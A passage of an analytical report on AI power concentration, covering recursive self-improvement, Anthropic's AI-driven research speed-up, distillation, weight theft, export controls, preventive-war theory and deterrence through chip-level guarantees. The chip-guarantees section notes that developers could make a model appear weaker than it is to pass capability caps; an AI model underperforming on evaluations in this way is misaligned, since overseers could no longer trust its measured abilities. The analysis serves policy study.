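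Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for when such a process would keep accelerating on its own, without extra researchers or computing power. Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard it is to find further improvements, and they make AI more capable, which helps researchers find them. The condition is:

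s + pq > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. The direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new discoveries is *s*, the effect of AI capability on that rate is *p*, and the effect of algorithms on AI capability is *q*. With invented values of *s* = 0.6, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, the sum *s* + *pq* is 0.9, so the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *p* rises to 0.8, the sum is 1.08 and progress speeds up by itself. The sum can exceed 1 before AI does all the research, and it can be below 1 even afterwards if new ideas become hard enough to find.

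Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimated that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since AI coding agents arrived. They think this figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. But a shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could weaken this feedback loop. AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work, which would produce a larger lead on benchmarks than in industry or war.

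Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published more direct evidence on 17 September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to Anthropic's new index, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people under close direction in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

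The rise is striking, but Claude models assessed Claude's own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. One Claude model studied how staff carried out the tasks, and another graded the level of automation. A share of tasks is also different from a gain in speed. If tasks that had taken 26 per cent of the time now took none, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

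Anthropic's own estimates of the gain in speed stayed below a factor of two until the autumn. Its public risk report in August described the gain as large but short of a doubling, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document released with the model, put the figure at 1.5 or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

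An outside review has since given a higher estimate. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main finding was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It also reports that the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, allowing for other sources of error.

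There are good reasons to treat the estimate cautiously. The benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight, since speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The public also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details might help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that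 AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also casts doubt on company reports as a source of early warning. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa describes a private version of the August report in which Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the speed-up already exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in that version. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had noted in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated research came almost entirely from what companies chose to release.

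A doubling of speed is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a company can speed up once and then stay at the new speed. Self-sustaining acceleration would mean that the speed kept rising with no extra computing power or staff, and one year of data can't show that. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

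### A fast frontier and a growing lead

These figures measure how fast the best systems improve, but the formula for T uses how much faster one developer improves than the others, so they can't be used in it directly. Suppose two companies' systems both double in capability every four months, and one company is four months ahead. Its system is twice as capable as its rival's today and still will be in ten years. Both systems improve very fast, but g − h is zero, so T is infinite.

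Now suppose AI helps both companies double every two months instead. If the ratio stays at two, the follower is only two months behind. If the follower stays four months behind, perhaps because it learns each technique only after four months, the ratio rises to four and stays there. The ratio keeps growing only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. If the leader doubles every two months and the follower still takes four, the ratio doubles every four months, which is the fastest case in the first table.

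It is hard to tell whether anything like this is happening, because METR examined only Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. That might mean Anthropic is speeding up more than the rest of the field. But METR had data on Anthropic's unreleased models and presumably not on other companies', so the comparison may overstate the difference.

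The leading companies' released models had very similar ratings in March. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53 times in 100. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was 79 points behind Anthropic, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61 times in 100. These votes may not reflect differences in how well the models do difficult research, but they don't show any one company far ahead of the others.

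The greater danger is a lead that competitors and governments can't see. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that Anthropic's acceleration is visible only if you count its unreleased models. According to METR, the company finished training three such models between July and October. A developer that used its best systems mainly for its own research could pull ahead for months while public ratings hardly changed, and all of those months would count toward its rivals' delay in responding.

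## Catching up by copying, trade and leaks

A lead can shrink without anybody deciding to oppose it. A company that hires an engineer from the market leader, or takes the leader's product apart to see how it works, narrows the gap even if it only wants to make money. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge and technology from the leader to others through trade, copying, movement of people, leaks or theft. It avoids many of the obstacles that delayed the opponents of Qin and Napoleon, because nobody has to judge the leader's intentions or hold an alliance together.

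Diffusion raises *h*, the rivals' growth rate in the formula for T, because copying a discovery usually costs less than making it. A follower far behind has the most to copy, so the effect is strongest when the lead is large. The effect fades as the follower gets close, and copying alone cannot take the follower past the leader.

### How knowledge gets out

Followers can catch up most easily by using what a leader publishes. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. If a leader stops publishing, its rivals still benefit from learning that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and disclosed little about its training. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026),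 an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that understood a new method on the first day would still have to train a model with it, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example.

Employees carry knowledge that companies never publish, such as which experiments failed, and it spreads as quickly as they can change jobs. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Companies there have to rely on high pay to keep employees and on limiting what each one is told. Epoch AI doubts that this movement gives companies that are behind much of an advantage. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller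 companies such as Mistral, in France, but others move in the other direction, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

A buyer can also take a product apart. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and Soviet engineers copied them almost part for part. Their version, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, but that December the Americans flew a prototype jet bomber. A leader can refuse to sell its products, but then it loses the revenue, and a determined rival will usually get hold of a few samples anyway.

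AI companies mostly sell access to their models over the internet, so customers cannot take the models apart. But customers can train another model on the answers they receive, which is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, then trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. This takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI reports that around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

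In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe it greatly shortens development. The agencies are hardly neutral, and Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

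Distillation can begin on the day a model goes on sale. The leader can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning from customers, but the agencies describe how the accused companies get round such measures by spreading requests over many providers and buying access from grey-market resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that buying other customers' past conversations with the model is even harder to stop. The surest defence is to keep the best model off the market, which is expensive.

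Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, rarely produces a copy as good as the original. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers and tested them on graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 62 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of the leader's abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

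The fastest way to catch up is through open release, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. A follower with no model of its own can then get one almost immediately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, stresses that the developer cannot then recall the copies, see how people use them, or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. The companies furthest ahead seldom publish their best weights, so open release mostly lifts everyone else to a level just below the frontier. A leader cannot stop its competitors from publishing their weights unless the government bans it. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

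Theft could give a follower the leader's best model before its release. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours. If the company capped outgoing data at a thousandth of that rate, the transfer would take about three months. There is no well-documented case of a government stealing a leading company's weights, but smaller breaches have happened. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Stolen weights would save a follower months, much as espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme a year or two, but the follower would not learn from them how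 to build the next model.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by taking its newest model and finding when the leaders first had one equally good. Most compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open models are Chinese.

Epoch AI compares models using its Capabilities Index. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes a later figure for cyber tasks, such as exploiting software flaws. AISI has also tested models on cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models in five fields. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index designed to compare models over time, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a figure for China based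 on dozens of tests.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
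| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 93 days |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese and American models, general ability | About 6½ months |

Raschka's figure shows how the lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had improved on it, so the lag had grown by 29 days.

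The choice of test explains much of the spread in these estimates. CAISI included two tests whose questions developers could not have used in training, and it found the longest lag in the table. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a gap of four months on public tests would actually be nearly eight.

An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did very well on some tests and badly on others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave its results on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious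 kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. Breaking into software matters more to the balance of power than building web pages, so the Axios headline was premature.

Extrapolating from one index is also risky. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend of a popular index and found that the gap between open and closed models would vanish on 3 December 2026. He did not believe it, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a gap of 93 days, using another index from the same company.

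The leading developers are closer to one another than to their followers. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Leads that short cannot have been decisive, though the frequent changes may partly reflect the timing of releases.

All these figures cover only public models, so they miss any lead a company has built up in private, as Raschka notes. If a leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, and the follower releases its own model as soon as it is ready, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of seven. The bias grows if leaders hold back more of their best models to prevent distillation.

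### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

When progress speeds up, a follower whose lag in months stays the same still falls further behind in capability, as in the earlier example of two AI companies. If the leader's capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable. Mozilla puts the lag of open models at about 4.4 months and the doubling time of closed ones at 5.5 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Closed models are therefore 0.8 doublings ahead and can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. In the table, the lag stays at 4.4 months while the doubling time shortens.

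| Leader's doubling time | Leader's advantage with a lag of 4.4 months |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.74 times |
| 2.2 months | 4 times |
| 1.1 months | 16 times |
| 0.55 months | 256 times |

Followers would have to shorten their lag in proportion to the fall in doubling time to keep the leader's advantage constant. AI could help them reconstruct methods faster, but it would speed up recruitment and construction less.

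### Could a leader stop the spread?

Davidson considers diffusion the most convincing objection to his own argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, because trade could spread the technology. If American companies had AI that could do any mental work, it would be worth most in combination with factories, machines and manual workers, and most of those are outside the United States. A company could earn a great deal by having its AI show a German factory how to build better robots, and if it turned down the deal, a competitor would probably take it. The robots would then be in Germany, where other engineers could study them and the government could tax their output. Both parties to the deal would gain, and neither has any reason to care that it would also help the rest of the world catch up.

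He concludes that a leading country could outgrow the others only if it made a concerted effort to stop diffusion and its government blocked sales that would make the country richer. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls in order to leave authoritarian countries behind.

One critic replied, in the online discussion of his essay, that people hire, spy and dismantle products at human speed. If the leading country made progress at a hundred times the normal pace, a copy that took a year to produce would be a hundred years of normal progress behind. The critic also expected leaks and spying to decrease once AI systems replaced human researchers, because rivals would find few people who knew the important secrets and could be bribed or recruited. A company could also control what its AI systems sent out more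 easily than what thousands of employees told their friends.

Davidson agreed about spying but thought it had always mattered less than what companies sell and publish. He also pointed out that followers would have their own AI. A finished product gives a copier clues that its inventor never had, so if AI speeds up inventing a hundredfold, it should speed up copying at least as much. The critic accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but did not expect a country six months behind to have it in time. Davidson conceded that six months might be too long in a very fast burst of software progress. Followers could still recover if the burst ended while the leader still had years of factory-building ahead.

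Both sides therefore think a lot depends on how good the followers' AI is during the fastest period. This makes the measured lags less reassuring than they look, since several are close to the six months in the example. But a hundredfold speed-up is far beyond anything in the current evidence. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic, and at twice the normal pace, a follower six months behind is missing only about a year of progress at the old speed. Ordinary copying could probably close that gap.

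### Chip export controls

Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest details. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. It announced further limits on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times.

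A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. If progress depended only on chips, China should be much further behind than six and a half months. Epoch AI still considers computing power the biggest influence on who can compete at the frontier, but thinks distillation partly makes up for a shortage. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, also warns that distillation could undercut the controls. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them from data centres abroad.

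In April 2026 Epoch AI did not expect the gap between American and Chinese models to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had said it might even be widening. In the longer run, the gap depends partly on whether China can make enough advanced chips itself, and export controls give it a strong reason to try. The controls may therefore slow China's response to an American lead for a few years but make that response stronger afterwards. This would work in Washington's favour if the lead became decisive in the meantime, but otherwise it might not.

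The controls will matter more if AI systems take over AI research. Anyone can copy an open model's weights for almost nothing, but running the model takes chips, and a country with 16 times as many can run 16 times as many copies. If those copies do research, the country has 16 times the research staff. It could pull ahead of a rival with the same model, so stealing or publishing weights would not be enough to restore the balance.

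Suppliers have some power over a leader. In the discussion of his essay, Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse a leader's terms, wait six months, and deal with the next company to reach the same level of AI. That would work only if the leader couldn't use those six months to replace ASML's machines or sabotage the follower.

### Buterin's case for spreading technology on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks societies should speed up diffusion. In his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025), he worries about companies as well as states. He starts from increasing returns, where an actor with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice as much progress, so the gap keeps widening, as in Davidson's growth model.

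In Buterin's account, diseconomies of scale and diffusion have historically limited how far a leader could pull ahead. Members of large organisations quarrel, duplicate work and pursue their own interests, while diffusion helps laggards catch up. He thinks that technology is now weakening both limits. Automation lets a few people run what once took thousands, which reduces the problems that come with size. People can also use modern products without gaining control over them. A farmer in 1950 could repair his tractor or copy a part from it, but a chatbot user can't inspect or alter the chatbot, and the company can cut off access at any time.

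One of his remedies is for governments to mandate diffusion. The European Union already requires phones to use a common charging socket, which makes it harder to lock customers into one company's accessories. He also suggests banning non-compete contracts, which would spread what employees know, and taxing products according to how closed they are. Such measures can take a long time. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban on non-competes in April 2024, but a court struck it down before it took effect.

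Buterin also favours adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making something that works with another company's product without that company's permission. Ad blockers are an example. This needs no legislation, although the company may sue or change its product to break the connection. Neither remedy helps much with a model that its developer never releases, because outsiders have nothing to connect to and regulators may not know it exists.

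One objection to spreading powerful technology is that it also spreads the ability to do harm. If a model can help someone design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, a thousand owners of such models may be more dangerous than one. Some people conclude that safety requires concentrating power. Buterin instead proposes developing defensive technology, including more secure software and better protection against disease, and making it widely available. He argues that people who can defend themselves have less reason to accept a dominant power in exchange for safety.

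This answer depends on defence keeping up with the spread of offensive abilities. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It estimates that they have only four to seven months. Some defensive work also helps attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

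## Preventive attack and agreed limits

If a rival expects to fall too far behind before copying the leader can help, it can attack while it still has a chance of winning, or it can ask the leader to accept limits. War is so destructive that both sides should prefer limits, but the leader would have to keep to them later, when it was stronger and had less reason to.

### Why a growing state's promises may be worth little

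In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on a deal that both should prefer to war. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning a disputed province, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. Each can expect two-fifths of the original value from a war, so both should prefer to split the province in half. Part of Fearon's answer was that states know things about their own strength that others don't, and have reasons to bluff. Another part was the commitment problem, which arises because a rising state can't bind itself not to use its future strength. The declining state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

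Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. In a simple example, two states divide the revenue of a border region, which is worth 1 in each of two periods, and they value both periods equally. One state is rising and would win a war today with a probability of 0.3. A war today would settle who gets the revenue in both periods, and for simplicity it costs nothing. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total.

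If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole revenue in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will accept no less than it could expect from a war then. If its chance of winning has risen to 0.5, the declining state keeps 0.5, for a total of up to 1.5. This is more than the 1.4 it can expect from fighting now, so the two can settle. If the chance has risen to 0.8, the declining state keeps only 0.2, for a total of at most 1.2, so it does better by fighting now.

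Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning today and p₂ its chance in the second period. Fighting now gives the declining state 2(1 − p₁), and waiting gives it at most 1 + (1 − p₂). Fighting is better when

p₂ > 2p₁

so the declining state prefers war if the rising state's chance of winning will more than double.

In the case that ends in war, the rising state would be willing to promise to take only 0.6 in the second period. If it kept that promise, the declining state would get 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, as much as from fighting, and both states would be better off than in a war that did any damage. But in the second period the rising state can get 0.8 by threatening war, and nobody can make it accept 0.6. The declining state foresees this, so it fights, although neither state is aggressive or misinformed.

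The losses from war can make peace easier. If each side lost 0.05 by fighting, and the declining state could claim everything the two saved by avoiding war in the second period, it would tolerate a rise to 0.7 instead of 0.6.

### Why the speed of the shift matters

The same rise from 0.3 to 0.8 may stay peaceful if it comes in two steps, from 0.3 to 0.5 and later from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose that at each step the current period counts as much as everything after it. Neither step doubles the rising state's chance of winning. At the first step, the declining state would get 1.4 from fighting and up to 1.5 from waiting. At the second, it would get 1.0 from fighting and up to 1.2 from waiting. It therefore gives way both times and ends up as weak as if the whole shift had come at once.

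Dividing the rise into steps helps only if enough time passes between them. The rising state can compensate its rival only from what the two divide before the shift, and a faster shift leaves less to divide. If *w* is the share of the total value that comes before the shift, the declining state prefers war when p₂ > p₁ / (1 − w). The table shows how far the rising state's chance of winning can increase from 0.3 before the declining state prefers war.

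| Share of the value that comes before the shift | Highest later chance that still allows peace |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.60 |
| 25 per cent | 0.40 |
| 10 per cent | 0.33 |
| 5 per cent | 0.32 |

A rise from 0.3 to 0.5 was peaceful in the original example, but it leads to war if only a tenth of the value comes before it. If governments discount the future by 5 per cent a year, the rising state's chance of winning can grow by only about 5 per cent a year without war, so going from 0.3 to 0.8 takes about twenty years. Fast growth therefore makes both peace and rebalancing less likely, because it leaves less time for compensation and for countermeasures.

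Real governments start fewer preventive wars than this arithmetic suggests. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, the American Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace while the United States was still far ahead. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A war against the Soviet Union would have been enormously expensive, and the arithmetic also leaves out moral objections and allies. Governments also do not know their chances of winning as precisely as the arithmetic assumes.

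In 1950 the United States was ahead and expected its rival to catch up, which is also the situation Copeland studied. A fast-growing lead in AI reverses these roles, because the leader is also the rising state. Its rivals have to decide whether to act before it is too far ahead to catch.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

In Fearon's and Powell's examples, power shifts by itself. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that states usually choose to build the weapons that make them stronger. If a rival could see every step, and would lose little enough in a war for its threat to be believable, a state considering a nuclear bomb would know that an attack would come before the bomb was ready. It would not start the programme, and there would be no war. In their account, preventive war becomes likely when the rival cannot see what the other state is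 doing and has to act on suspicion.

Suppose the rival would lose 10 units if the programme were finished and 4 if it fought a preventive war. If the rival cannot tell whether the programme exists, it is better off attacking whenever it puts the chance above 40 per cent. A government that attacked each time it correctly put the chance at 50 per cent would fight half its preventive wars against programmes that did not exist.

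Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Washington said Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and inspectors found after the invasion that it was not. Iraq could have done more to show this beforehand, but it is hard to prove, because inspectors who find nothing at one site cannot easily rule out another. A government that opens everything to inspection also shows its enemies how weak its defences are.

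Software is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, and a government could keep its best models unreleased, as Anthropic has. A rival could miss a real lead in AI or act on an intelligence report of a lead that didn't exist.

### Deterrence by threatening a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes keeping the peace through the threat of preventive action. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to disable a rival's project before it produces a superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at everything of strategic importance. Since every government would expect this, none would race ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.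 They think it already roughly describes the current situation and that governments should make it more stable.

The two kinds of deterrence differ in timing. A state with a secure nuclear force can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate, but a state that relies on MAIM has to act before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, because afterwards it may be unable to. It must therefore be able to track the leader's progress and know at what point it would act. It also needs a way to delay the project without starting a general war.

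In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the argument into three claims. For simplicity, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, though the roles could be reversed. The first claim is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. The second is that China then acts against American AI development and delays it by at least six months. The third is that the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Delaney puts the probability of the first claim at about 70 per cent, and of the second and third at about 60 per cent each if the claims before them hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

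That figure is sensitive to small changes in the estimates; adding ten points to each would raise it to 39 per cent. It may also be too low as an estimate of deterrence, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Delaney notes that if the United States expected China to act and itself to back down, its best policy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

Delaney is fairly optimistic that China would see an American lead developing, because he expects it to watch American AI closely and doubts that American companies can keep their secrets. But a government can have excellent information about a project and still misjudge what it will lead to. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will ever become superintelligent, so Beijing might watch a decisive lead develop without recognising it. China may also have no time to respond if AI improves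 too quickly, while the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth stopping if it improves slowly. Delaney thinks an intermediate pace, over months to years, would probably give China enough time to notice and respond. A single government can at least move faster than the coalition against Napoleon did.

It is harder to say when a rival should act. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. People often suggest recursive self-improvement as the line, but Delaney considers even that fuzzy and continuous. The leader could also add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a confrontation. Even METR, which saw unpublished figures from Anthropic and knew more than a foreign intelligence service usually would, concluded only that the company might have passed its own early-warning threshold.

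Defenders of MAIM answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. As Delaney points out, Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than if it knew nothing would happen. A rival could also begin with mild measures, which would show the leader where the danger lay and leave time to negotiate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the RAND Corporation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja similarly argued that deterrence does not require perfect information or perfectly clear thresholds, and that governments can improve both by talking to each other. This is a good answer if the lead grows over years, but if the leader needs only eight months, a rival that starts with mild measures and waits to see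 their effect may use up most of the time it has.

The requirement that the means be both effective and limited may be the hardest to meet. Data centres serve the wider economy and the armed forces as well as AI developers, so the leader could mistake a limited action for the start of a war. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflicts, which suggests that China would hesitate to attack. The United States might also not believe the threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

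The commitment problem also affects any attempt to make the threat unnecessary. The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. One possibility he mentions is building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that prevent anyone from replacing them with systems that would. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. He also notes that even an unbeatable United States might leave China alone, because the harm from a confrontation could outweigh the gain. That may be true, but a Chinese government that relied on it would be risking its survival.

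If China held back American AI while developing its own as fast as possible, the United States would probably retaliate. Delaney therefore expects that if China were worried enough to act, it would be willing to limit its own development in exchange for an American slowdown.

Catching up by copying makes preventive action less likely, because a rival that expects to have a similar system in six months can wait. Export controls may weaken that expectation. Russia has less hope of keeping up than China, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to act. A leader that wants to avoid a preventive attack therefore has some reason not to be too far ahead.

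### Limits built into chips

If promises are the problem, governments could look for ones that are hard to break. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, examines one way to do this. It proposes adding a second processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report what the chip had been used for, so that other countries could check whether the chip's owner was keeping an agreement. It could also enforce an agreement by blocking forbidden computations.

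Enforcement comes closer than verification to solving Fearon's problem. A state that agrees only to be checked can break its word and accept the consequences. With enforced rules, the chips would accept a change to the rules only if all or most of the participating governments had signed it cryptographically. A state could still leave the agreement by manufacturing ordinary chips, but that would give the others time to respond.

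Aarne and Petrie use the term "balance of power guarantees" for agreements that stop one state from getting too far ahead in AI. They describe several kinds and openly acknowledge the weaknesses of these agreements.

| Guarantee | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on inputs | Limits the size of models, or the data or computing power used to train them | Better algorithms get more out of the same inputs |
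| Cap on capability | Limits how well models may score on tests | Developers could cheat on the tests, and a state with more chips could still use its models more widely |
| Shared access | Lets rivals use the leader's best models | Chips can hardly enforce it without a trusted third party |
| Mutual veto | Lets each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing power, or block new kinds of training | A veto that covers only new kinds of training is hard to build |
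| Joint project | Moves all frontier development into one international project | Governments would have to give up a great deal |

In the two-period example, a cap that held the rising state's later chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.8 would be just enough for peace, so it would not have to stop the rise altogether. Caps on inputs are the easiest to check but the most likely to fail, because a state with more computing power could use AI to find better algorithms and pull ahead without exceeding the cap. Caps on capability deal with this directly, but developers would have a motive to make a model look weaker than it was.

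Under shared access, a lagging state could run the leader's model privately on its own chips. The leader could not withdraw the model, and the lagging state could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards. Such a treaty would spread the technology, but like other forms of diffusion, it would not make up for a shortage of chips.

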